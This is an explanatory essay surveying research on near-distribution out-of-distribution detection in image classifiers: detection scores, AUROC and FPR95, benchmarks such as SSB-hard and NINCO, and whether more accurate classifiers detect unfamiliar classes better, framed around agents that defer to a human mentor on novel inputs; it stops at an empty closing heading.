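# Does detecting near-distribution novelty depend on how well a model represents the world?

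## What is near-distribution novelty, and why might detecting it require understanding?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of categories, so a bird classifier shown a house number will still return a species, sometimes with high confidence. A detector gives each input a detection score, and if the score falls below a threshold, the system treats the input as novel and withholds its answer. House numbers are fairly easy to catch this way, but a bird species missing from the list is much harder because it has a beak and feathers like the listed species. Researchers call that kind of input a near-distribution novelty, or near-OOD.

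Detecting novelty matters to AI safety because nobody can prepare a system for every situation it will meet. A system that acts when its input is familiar, and otherwise stops or asks a person, might be safe even if there is much it doesn't know. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) motivate the whole field this way in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, arguing that a system that detects an anomaly can start a conservative fallback policy or defer to human judgment.

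Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turned the proposal into an algorithm with a proof. Their agent lives in an environment where some errors are permanent, as a car crash is, and it has a mentor who will demonstrate the right action on request. At each step the agent computes what it would do by default. It then measures the distance from the present state to the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is within a threshold ε, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks, copies the mentor, and records the answer. The proof needs an assumption called local generalization: copying into state s an action that the mentor took in state s′ costs at most L‖s − s′‖ in safety, where L is a constant. Given that and some standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor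 goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. (Slowly, though. In a state space of n dimensions both totals grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which for large n is barely slower than time itself.)

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a later version that does not use a distance. A moment counts as novel if a short computable rule can distinguish it from every earlier moment. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a hugely negative one. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever its predicted value drops below a fixed level, a mentor takes over.

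Both results largely take detection for granted. The Golden Handcuffs agent reasons with a universal prior, an idealisation that no computer can run. It therefore has every simple computable distinction available from the start, whereas a trained network has only those it has learned. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can compute distances between states perfectly. They liken this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem.

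### The objection

Plaut and colleagues raise the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. The two would normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but in this example the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm. An encoding that treats size as a single number places the spots close together, so the agent finds the second one familiar and reuses an action that is wrong for it. A better encoding would place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent only needs to detect unfamiliar states, not to have that encoding, and they argue that detection is the easier problem.

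The objection is that the two problems may be the same one. Set out in steps:

1. The proposal keeps people safe only if the system notices novel inputs that closely resemble known ones, since those are the inputs on which it would otherwise act with misplaced confidence.
2. A detector computes its score from the system's internal representation of the input, so it cannot separate two inputs that the representation runs together.
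3. What separates a near-distribution novelty from the known cases is the same sort of fine difference that separates the known cases from one another, and a representation that captures such differences already amounts to understanding the domain.
4. The point of the proposal was to make systems safe that lack this understanding.
5. So the systems that need the safeguard are the ones in which it will not work.

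If a representation maps two images to the same vector, no score computed from that vector can separate them. Real networks seldom produce exactly the same vector for two different images, so in practice this claim is one of degree. The claim about fine differences is easier to test by experiment. If it is right, detection should improve as classifiers get better at telling known classes apart, a correlation that Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition*. Detection should improve further when a network has learned from a wider range of categories. No benchmark will settle whether this improvement should be called "understanding".

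### Known classes and two kinds of novelty

The definitions come from image classification. Vaze and colleagues write C for the set of known classes, the ones a classifier has labels for. In closed-set testing, every test image belongs to a class in C, and closed-set accuracy is the share of images the model labels correctly. In open-set recognition, test images may also come from a second set of classes, U, which the training labels never covered. The model then returns both probabilities over the classes in C and a score for whether the image belongs to C at all. Out-of-distribution detection requires only the score, and researchers usually use the term to include shifts unrelated to categories, such as a change in low-level image statistics.

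Novel inputs differ in how far they lie from the classes a model knows. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) illustrate this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* with three standard collections of small images. The model's known classes are the hundred categories of CIFAR-100, which include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. Street-view house numbers are far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) for this model because digits look like nothing in CIFAR-100. The ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cats, deer, frogs and trucks, are near-OOD because they are absent from CIFAR-100 but similar in meaning to some of its classes.

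The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classes unseen dog breeds as near-OOD but puts visually similar medical conditions in a separate "fine-grained" category, though the objection applies to both. The basis for separating near from far also changes with the data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that much of the field reports on, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort the CIFAR test sets by their content. ImageNet's thousand categories already cover much of what appears in images, and they found meaning too ambiguous to sort by, so they sorted its test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition.

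### Three detection scores

A network turns an image x into a representation f(x), a vector of learned features, usually read off just before the output layer. The output layer is linear. It computes one number z_k for each known class k, called a logit, and a larger logit means a better match. The softmax function then converts the K logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

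The oldest of the three scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

S_MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x)

The probability a classifier assigns to its top class is a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the digit it ranked most likely an average probability of 91%. But a detector only needs known inputs to score higher than novel ones, and real digits scored higher than the noise often enough for the detector to work.

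Maximum softmax probability has trouble when the list of classes is long. Similar classes share the probability between them, so a perfectly ordinary dog can get a low score because the network cannot decide between two breeds. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed skipping the normalisation and using the maximum logit:

S_MaxLogit(x) = max_k z_k

Suppose there are three classes and an image has logits 5, 5 and 0. It matches two classes strongly, yet its maximum softmax probability is only 0.50. An image with logits 2, 0 and 0 matches no class very well but gets 0.79. The softmax score therefore ranks the second image as more familiar. Using the maximum logit instead (5 against 2) reverses the ranking. When the known classes were the scene categories of Places365, switching from the softmax score to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC, a measure of detection defined below, from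 0.76 to 0.86.

Mahalanobis distance goes back to the representation. For each known class c, compute the mean μ_c of its training representations, then a single covariance matrix Σ that records how widely features vary around their class means. Fort and colleagues write the score as

S_Maha(x) = −min_c ½ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the distance to the nearest class mean, squared and halved, with each direction scaled by its normal variation. The minus sign makes high scores mean "familiar", as with the other two. A deviation lowers the score more in directions where the known data vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1, a deviation of 2 units from the mean lowers the score by 0.5 along the first and by 2 along the second.

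All three scores are functions of f(x). The logits are a linear map of it, and the Mahalanobis score uses it directly. If f maps an image of an unlisted warbler to the same vector as an image of a listed one, the two images get the same value on all three scores, and on any other score computed only from f(x).

### AUROC and FPR95

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

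For example, if three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel images score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one known and one novel image. The known image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods and somewhat remote from use, since a deployed system has to draw the line somewhere. FPR95 draws it. Set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of known inputs, then report the share of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts. Lower is better. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three known images means accepting all three, so the threshold sits at 0.6. The novel image at 0.7 gets through and the one at 0.3 does not, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. A detector with a respectable-looking AUROC has let in half the novelties. (Some papers reverse the signs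 and treat high scores as evidence of novelty. Reversing every score leaves the AUROC as it was.)

### The gap between near and far

Early results already showed that novel inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested whether its softmax scores could distinguish the newspaper's words from those of other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, whose prose is closer to a newspaper's. For images, Fort and colleagues reported that the best previous AUROC was about 0.99 for CIFAR-100 against house numbers and about 0.85 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They raised the second figure to 0.96 with pretrained networks.

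In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022) studied this gap in novelty detection, a stricter version of the task. The training data are all "normal" and have no class labels, so the detector cannot use what a classifier has learned about its categories. The standard test treats one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, as normal and the other nine, including cars and ships, as anomalies. By 2022, good methods scored well above 0.9 on this test. Mirzae and colleagues replaced the nine classes with the single most similar class from CIFAR-100, which made the task more like telling dogs from foxes, and performance fell by up to 20 percentage points. PANDA, a leading method that adapts a pretrained network, dropped from 0.96 to 0.77.

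Some of that fall comes from the test's design. Mirzae and colleagues defined the "nearest" CIFAR-100 class as the one with the lowest AUROC, and picking the worst of a hundred classes guarantees a drop. Their tests on naturally similar classes don't have this flaw, and they also show a drop. CSI, a method trained from scratch, scored 0.94 on the standard CIFAR-10 test but 0.50, which is chance, on types of white blood cell. Methods that started with pretrained networks scored 0.84 to 0.87 on the same cell types.

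To address this, they trained an image generator on the normal class, stopped it before it had fully learned, and taught a pretrained network to separate its slightly wrong pictures from real ones. This brought the CIFAR near-novelty score to 0.90. The score depended heavily on how much the fakes differed from real pictures, and it fell to 0.68 when the generator was trained until its pictures were nearly right.

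The gap has not closed since. The detector in *Geometry over Density* (2026) scores 0.9999 at telling celebrity faces from house numbers, but only 0.547 at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The two tests use different known classes, so the comparison is loose, but the detector is nearly perfect on gross novelty and close to useless on subtle novelty. *DUO* (2026), which also builds on image-generating diffusion models, averages 0.835 on near-OOD pairs from the CIFAR family and is considered the best diffusion-based detector on those pairs.

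### SSB-hard and NINCO

For models with ImageNet's thousand categories as their known classes, two test sets of near novelties carry most of the evidence.

SSB-hard is part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues. They wanted novelties that differ from the known classes in meaning. In older tests, they argued, a detector might be responding to a true difference of category or merely to low-level quirks of the second set of pictures, and nobody could say which. The full ImageNet database arranges its categories in a tree, in which an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. For each category outside the known thousand, Vaze and colleagues counted the steps through the tree to every known class and added them up. They sorted the candidates by this total and took a thousand close ones as the hard set and a thousand distant ones as the easy set, with 50,000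 images in each. A maximum-logit detector on a standard network scored 0.79 on the easy set and 0.73 on the hard one, so distance in the tree does track difficulty, though loosely. One reason may be that the total runs over all thousand known classes. A category right next to one of them and remote from the other 999 would come out as distant. (OpenOOD uses a slightly smaller copy of the hard set, with 49,000 images in 980 categories.)

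SSB-hard has a worse defect. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 randomly chosen images from it and found that 41.6% of the ones they could judge showed a known class. Some labels overlap, such as "rainbow lorikeet" in the novel set and the known class "lorikeet", and some images happen to include a known object. A good detector ought to accept these images, but the benchmark counts that as an error.

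NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is their replacement. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species of living things, and the rest include foods, places and items from nursing homes. The three researchers inspected every image themselves and removed any doubtful ones, using a classifier's five best guesses to remind them of the thousand known classes. They also defined classes carefully. For example, the northern elephant seal counts as novel because it lacks the external ears of sea lions, a known class, among other differences.

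On some of NINCO's classes, nearly every detector fails. The best detector in the study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks tend to take for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they take for bagels. The seals are hard for people too, but the images do show the difference, since a vision transformer with labels for all of full ImageNet's categories, including fur seals, identified 92% of the same seals correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions. The detector that failed was itself pretrained on full ImageNet, so having learned from fur seals was not enough, and the features used to compute the score must also preserve the distinction.

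### Three senses of understanding

The objection leans heavily on the word "understanding", which can mean at least three things here.

The weakest is discrimination, where the representation puts members of different categories in different places. A network could do this for fur seals and sea lions without having a name for either. Category knowledge goes further and means knowing what the things are, such as that this animal is a fur seal and that fur seals have certain habits and relatives. Practical understanding means knowing what a situation implies for action. Someone can know a great deal about seals without knowing what to do when one is lying across the road.

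*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) uses a driving example that separates noticing a novelty, identifying it, and knowing how to respond. A car encounters a black patch on the road unlike anything it has seen before. Noticing that the patch is different requires discrimination. The car then asks its passenger what the patch is and learns that it is tar, which gives it a category. If the car has no information about tar, it still has to ask what to do. The paper also argues that an agent needs a great deal of prior world knowledge to describe a novelty in useful terms. That seems right, and it would count against a safeguard that had to describe what it found. But the proposal doesn't require a description, since the car can stop at the patch and call for help without knowing that it is tar.

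So the objection works only if "understanding" means the same thing in steps 3 and 4. Measurements of features and accuracy can show, at most, that detecting near novelties takes discrimination. The proposal hoped to do without a different kind of understanding, which is mainly practical. A system that discriminates well but has little practical understanding would detect an unfamiliar case and be unable to handle it, which is exactly when it should ask.

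However, every new input differs from the old ones in some respect, and a detector that flagged every difference would never let the system act. It needs some way to determine which differences matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) describes near-OOD detection in these terms, as a question of how much deviation is acceptable within or between known classes, and treats it as a fundamentally different problem from spotting something wholly new. For a bird classifier, people decided which differences matter when they listed the species. There is no comparable list for the two spots on the X-ray. The 3 mm line matters only because the patient's risk differs on either side of it, so a detector that puts its boundary there must get it from someone, or something, that understands the risk.

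## Do more accurate classifiers detect unfamiliar classes better?

The objection is easier to test on image classifiers than on the X-ray spots, because the list of known classes already determines which differences matter. If the objection is right, a network that names the listed birds more accurately should also be better at noticing an unlisted one.

Vaze and colleagues found that detection of unknown classes improves as accuracy on known classes rises. In 2021 there were grounds to expect the opposite, and they considered that possibility. A classifier that fits its known classes very closely might discard every feature that doesn't help to separate them, including those that would reveal an unknown class.

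### The correlation of 2021

Their first experiment used a small convolutional network and the standard open-set recognition benchmarks of the time. For each benchmark, they trained the network on some classes of an image dataset and held out the rest as novel. In the handwritten-digit benchmark, six digits were known and four were novel. The hardest benchmark was TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones.

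They compared ordinary training, scored by maximum softmax probability, with two versions of a specialised method called ARPL. For each known class, ARPL learns a point in feature space that represents everything unlike that class, and it scores an image by its distance from these points. One version also generates confusing examples during training to stand in for unknown classes. Across methods and benchmarks, closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean the results fell exactly on a straight line.

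That figure pools the benchmarks, so some of the correlation reflects differences between datasets. Digits are easy to tell apart and unseen digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. This part of the correlation would exist even if improving a classifier did nothing for detection.

The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem, since every model in it has the same thousand known classes. Vaze and colleagues took published networks from several families and tested them on the easy and hard sets of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one, which is the order one would expect if fine distinctions matter most for near novelties. Within the ResNet family, whose members share a design and differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy one. (A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but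 its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unseen categories.)

### Better training for an old baseline

If accuracy helps detection, raising a network's accuracy should raise its AUROC. Vaze and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet. For years, papers had compared new methods on this dataset with a baseline AUROC of 0.577, not far above guessing. That baseline came from a 2018 study that trained its networks for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Vaze and colleagues used the same small network but trained it properly.

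| Training and score | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, maximum softmax probability | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| Same network, maximum logit | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs with a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |

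Almost all of the gain came from training. With the full training recipe, the old softmax score reached 0.827, and switching to the maximum logit added only 0.003.

The specialised methods then offered little improvement over the plain classifier. The improved training raised the published AUROC of the elaborate version of ARPL on TinyImageNet from 0.782 to 0.825, slightly below the plain classifier, and the two were practically identical when averaged over all six benchmarks. However, OpenHybrid, which fits a density model to the classifier's features, still beat the plain classifier on CIFAR-10, with 0.950 against 0.936. OSRCI, which trains on generated images of imaginary unknown classes, gained only 0.04 on TinyImageNet from the improved training, reaching 0.626, well below the plain classifier.

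Accuracy and AUROC rise together in the table (Vaze and colleagues give a correlation of 0.93), but a larger gain in accuracy doesn't always come with a larger gain in AUROC. Increasing the epochs from 200 to 600 added 2.7 points of accuracy and only 0.016 of AUROC, while warm-up and label smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.048 of AUROC. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full probability on the correct class. This acts directly on the outputs from which the detector computes its score, so it could change detection even without changing accuracy.

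### 525 ImageNet classifiers

Two years later, in a much larger survey, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, mostly with the maximum softmax probability as the score. They wanted to avoid a flaw in an earlier test set, ImageNet-O, whose makers had selected images that fooled one network, ResNet-50. Every other model in the survey did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, but that result shows little about those models.

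So they built a separate test for each classifier. They started with the full ImageNet categories outside the thousand known classes and removed doubtful ones, such as "bear" (because "brown bear" is a known class) and "pool table" (because pictures of one usually contain a pool ball, also a known class). For each remaining category, they averaged the model's confidence over 150 images. The higher the average, the harder the category is for that model to detect. They sorted the categories by this average and took groups of a thousand at eleven evenly spaced points, from level 0, the easiest, to level 10, the hardest. They then tested the classifier on fresh images from each group.

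Over all 525 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. (Rank correlation compares only orderings, so it doesn't assume a linear relationship.) The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. At levels 9 and 10, accuracy was no longer a useful predictor of AUROC, and at level 10 most models performed close to chance.

Accuracy was also a weaker guide to detection among the most accurate fifth of models, where the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some of that drop is statistical, since any correlation shrinks when the models differ less in accuracy. But another measure, how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, correlated more strongly with detection in this group (0.54 to 0.77) than across the whole collection (0.4 to 0.5).

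The tailored tests make models hard to compare, because two classifiers at the same level face different categories. Galil and colleagues show that the comparison is still valid at level 10, where each model faces its own hardest categories. Suppose model A does better on its hardest categories than model B does on B's. A must do at least as well on B's hardest categories as on its own, so it also does better on them than B does. A mirror-image argument works for level 0, but neither argument covers the levels between. Accuracy predicted detection fairly well at level 0 but not at level 10, which is the closer match to near-distribution novelty.

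Several kinds of model departed from the trend. Some vision transformers detected novelty better than any other architecture, while others trained on similar amounts of data did not. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs, a technique called distillation, consistently did better than otherwise identical networks. The best version of CLIP, an image-text model, beat 96% of the other models even though it had not been trained on the ImageNet classes.

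The best choice of score was also less clear than the earlier papers had suggested. Switching from softmax to the maximum logit made detection worse for most of the 525 models, although it improved detection by 10.6% for the best vision transformer.

### Does accuracy cause better detection?

Vaze and colleagues offered a theoretical reason to think so, based on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate:

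P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, reaches its minimum on unlimited data only when the classifier is calibrated. A more accurate model is presumably closer to that minimum, and so better calibrated. The argument is that if low confidence indicates a likely error, it should also indicate an unknown class.

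The last step doesn't follow, because calibration describes a classifier only on inputs from its known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on a hundred bird species and still give 99% confidence to its answer for every one of a thousand photographs of other species, even though all of those answers would be wrong.

Softmax probabilities estimate how likely each class is *given that the image belongs to one of the known classes*, so even an ideal classifier can be confident about a near novelty. For example, ImageNet has a class for the monarch butterfly but not for the viceroy, which looks almost the same apart from a black line across its hindwing. If a butterfly that looks like a viceroy must belong to a known class, it is almost certainly a monarch. In practice, all the models that Galil and colleagues studied labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

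Even so, accurate classifiers are generally not bad detectors. Vaze and colleagues also proposed a mechanism inside the network, based on the length of its feature vectors, which tend to be shorter for unfamiliar images. But this pattern was observed in trained networks and does not follow from their accuracy.

There is also some plain arithmetic in the correlation. AUROC averages over all known images, those the classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong. If a is the closed-set accuracy, then

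AUROC = a × A_right + (1 − a) × A_wrong

where A_right is the chance that a correctly labelled known image outscores a novel one, and A_wrong is the same chance for a mislabelled known image. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both quantities across 56 networks. For the maximum softmax probability, A_right averaged 0.907 and A_wrong 0.677. Classifiers tend to be unsure when they are wrong, so their mistakes on known images look like novelties.

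If accuracy rises by ten points and both numbers stay fixed, AUROC goes up by 0.023, even though the network scores novel images exactly as before. If the same gap held for the TinyImageNet networks of Vaze and colleagues, this effect alone would explain about a third of the rise in AUROC from 0.689 to 0.827.

The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, A_right and A_wrong were both about 0.897, so the arithmetic alone wouldn't raise the overall AUROC as accuracy increased. When Krumpl and colleagues averaged over all their detectors, A_right and A_wrong each changed with accuracy in the same way as the overall AUROC did.

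### Training that raises accuracy and harms detection

Krumpl and colleagues designed that 2026 study mainly to isolate the effect of training. In the earlier surveys, architecture and size varied along with accuracy, so a larger network might have been better at both classification and detection without one causing the other. Krumpl and colleagues used the ResNet-50 architecture and ImageNet training data throughout, and varied only the training recipe. They ran 21 detectors on each of the 56 networks, using eight sets of novel images that included SSB-hard and NINCO.

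Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, −0.08 above it, and only 0.04 over the whole range. The pattern was the same for near and far novelties, but the gap between the best and worst results was smaller for near ones.

Most of the networks in the rising part had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and somewhat lowers accuracy on normal ones. The rise may therefore reflect adversarial training more than accuracy.

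Among networks more accurate than the baseline, detection depended much more on the training recipe than on accuracy. AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of the same training image, gave 77.63% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.897. MixUp, which blends two different images and their labels, gave nearly the same accuracy, 77.55%, but an AUROC of 0.841. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, was the most accurate of the three at 78.62% but the worst at detection, with an AUROC of 0.797.

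How much harm a recipe does depends on the detector. SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the network's activations before computing a score, lost a lot of performance on the more accurate networks, while GRAM lost hardly any. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the activation-based methods are suited to networks trained with the standard recipe, which their designers used when developing them. The pairing of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did by itself, and the type of novelty explained 34%.

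An earlier paper, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), had found that the positive correlation Vaze helped establish in 2021 held on small datasets but reversed on large ones. The reversal rests on only four training methods, however, and two were variants of outlier exposure, in which the network sees a large collection of extra images during training and learns to assign them equal probability of belonging to each known class. This works very well when the extra images resemble the unfamiliar test images, but Wang and colleagues found that such images were hard to obtain at ImageNet's scale. The result is therefore weak evidence that accuracy itself harms detection on large datasets, but it does show that the positive correlation can disappear when the training methods change.

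Their most useful result for near novelties concerns MixUp, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%. The maximum-logit AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.866 against images from other datasets, but barely changed against held-out classes from the same kind of collection, going from 0.903 to 0.907. Wang and colleagues think that blending labels shrinks the largest feature magnitudes, on which the maximum logit relies. Krumpl and colleagues found the decline in every category on ImageNet, so it isn't safe to assume that the detection of near novelties is unaffected at a larger scale than CIFAR-10's small images.

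There is little evidence on newer architectures. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and most of the models in the survey by Galil and colleagues are from 2021 or before. Krumpl and colleagues ran a preliminary check on vision transformers, and the results agreed with their main findings.

The older inference still appears in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), which reports accuracies between 55% and 74% on known seizure types and concludes that a classifier of this quality limits how well any score can detect unknown ones. That may be right for a weak classifier, and it fits the rising part of the curve. But the paper's results also vary considerably with the score. With the same networks, the AUROC on unknown seizure types was 0.551 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.642 for the energy score, a smoothed version of the maximum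 logit.

At the other extreme, accuracy runs out of room before detection does. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compares two networks that recognise individual cattle by their noses. They name known animals correctly 99.53% and 99.86% of the time, and on that task there is almost nothing left to improve. With a threshold strict enough to admit only one unknown animal in a thousand, they correctly accept and identify 93.6% and 96.1% of known animals. The more accurate network is still ahead, but a difference of a third of a percentage point in accuracy gives little hint of the 2.5-point difference in use. (Vaze and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that their trend became less clear at very high accuracies.)

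### Close relatives

ImageNet's novel classes are varied. For a cleaner test of near novelty, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, used iNat2021, a dataset of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, all from scratch so that no network had already seen the test species. They then sorted the novel species by their distance from the known ones in the biological family tree, from species in the same genus to plants and fungi.

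Detection was hardest for the novel species closest to known ones. A single network using the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.680 on birds from a known genus and 0.753 on insects. The more a novel species resembles a known one, the more confidently the network misclassifies it as that species, which Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap."

Some of their results support Vaze and colleagues. Networks trained on species labels sorted birds into broader groups more accurately than networks trained on the broader groups, and they were also better at detecting birds from outside those groups. Learning finer distinctions improved both abilities, as one would expect from the objection.

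In another experiment, Lang and colleagues improved detection with little change in accuracy. During training, they penalized the network when its features made a bird's genus, family or order easy to predict. This was meant to discourage features that related species share, since those make a novel relative look familiar. With a moderate penalty, bird accuracy went from 67.4% to 67.6%, while AUROC on the nearest species rose from 0.680 to 0.699. On insects, accuracy went from 82.9% to 82.7% and AUROC from 0.753 to 0.766. A stronger penalty improved bird detection further but lowered accuracy, and beyond a certain strength detection fell as well.

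Lang and colleagues say this contradicts the 2021 correlation. I would make a weaker claim, because the gains are small and the method made more distant novelties harder to detect.

 

The experiment shows that a network can get better at detecting close relatives of the species it was trained on without getting better at classifying those species.

Vaze and colleagues give an example in which even perfect accuracy could not show whether an animal belongs to a new class. A classifier is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, then shown a poodle. The poodle is new if the classes are breeds, but not if they are dogs and cats. The classifier could label every Labrador and Shorthair correctly under either definition.

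Closed-set accuracy measures how well a network separates the listed classes from one another, but detecting an unlisted butterfly such as the viceroy depends on telling it apart from a listed one. Better training often helps with both, presumably because features that separate many known species tend to separate others too. Still, a network could classify every listed butterfly correctly without representing the black line on the viceroy's hindwing.

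## Why does detection depend on the features a network has learned?

A short proof shows how much worse detection gets when a network's features don't encode a difference that is visible in a photograph, such as the line on the viceroy's hindwing.

### The limit in principle

Let P be the distribution of feature vectors that a network produces for known images, and Q the distribution for novel ones. A detector applies some function s to a feature vector. Draw one known and one novel image at random, and call their scores S and S′. With ties counting as half,

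AUROC = Pr(S > S′) + ½ Pr(S = S′)

If P and Q are the same, S and S′ are independent draws from a single distribution. Swapping them changes nothing, so Pr(S > S′) = Pr(S′ > S). These two probabilities and Pr(S = S′) add up to 1, so the AUROC is ½, no better than guessing. This holds for any function s, so neither a more sophisticated score nor showing the designer the novel images in advance would help.

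Usually the two distributions overlap only in part. Total variation distance measures by how much they differ:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A of feature vectors

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At any threshold, the detector accepts some set A of feature vectors, and so accepts a share P(A) of known images and a share Q(A) of novel ones. These shares can differ by at most TV. If TV is 0.5, a detector that accepts 95% of known images must also accept at least 45% of the novel ones. (*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews how the same inequality limits software that tries to tell AI-written text from human writing.)

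This also puts a ceiling on AUROC. A detector that wrongly rejects a share t of known images can catch at most a share t + TV of the novel ones, and never more than all of them. The area under that line is

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(t + TV, 1) dt = ½ + TV − TV²/2

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) cites this bound when discussing AI-generated images. The AUROC can be at most 0.68 when the TV is 0.2, and at most 0.875 when it is 0.5.

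A network can reduce the total variation distance (TV) between two kinds of image but cannot increase it, because every set of feature vectors corresponds to the set of images that produce them. Its features might barely separate monarchs from viceroys even if the photographs themselves are perfectly separable. The limit on detection also depends on the kind of novelty, since the same features may separate butterflies from house numbers almost perfectly.

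### What training leaves out

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Distinguishing cats from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

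*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a general version for networks that learn without class labels. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task depends only on x₁. If the representation keeps only the information needed for the task, it contains nothing about x₂. Classes that differ only in x₂ then have the same distribution of features, so by the proof above, no score computed from those features can separate them.

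One study used photographs of faces with seven expressions and held out some of the expressions as novel. One network learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. That task rewards features that identify the picture, which need not include the expression. Distance scores on this network's features reached an AUROC of 0.55 at best, while an ordinary classifier trained with labels for the known expressions reached 0.71. With car models in place of expressions, the figures were 0.53 and 0.69.

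Labels don't remove the problem, because a network trained with labels can still discard whatever its known classes don't require. In a 2021 talk, *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that detection from a classifier's features should therefore not work. Yet it works fairly well, and he had no theory of why. One possibility he raised is that a large network, which almost stops changing once it fits its training data, happens by luck to reach that point before it has discarded the extra information.

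Yang and colleagues' theorem assumes that training discards all of that surplus. Finding out how much a real network keeps requires experiments.

### How much do the features contain?

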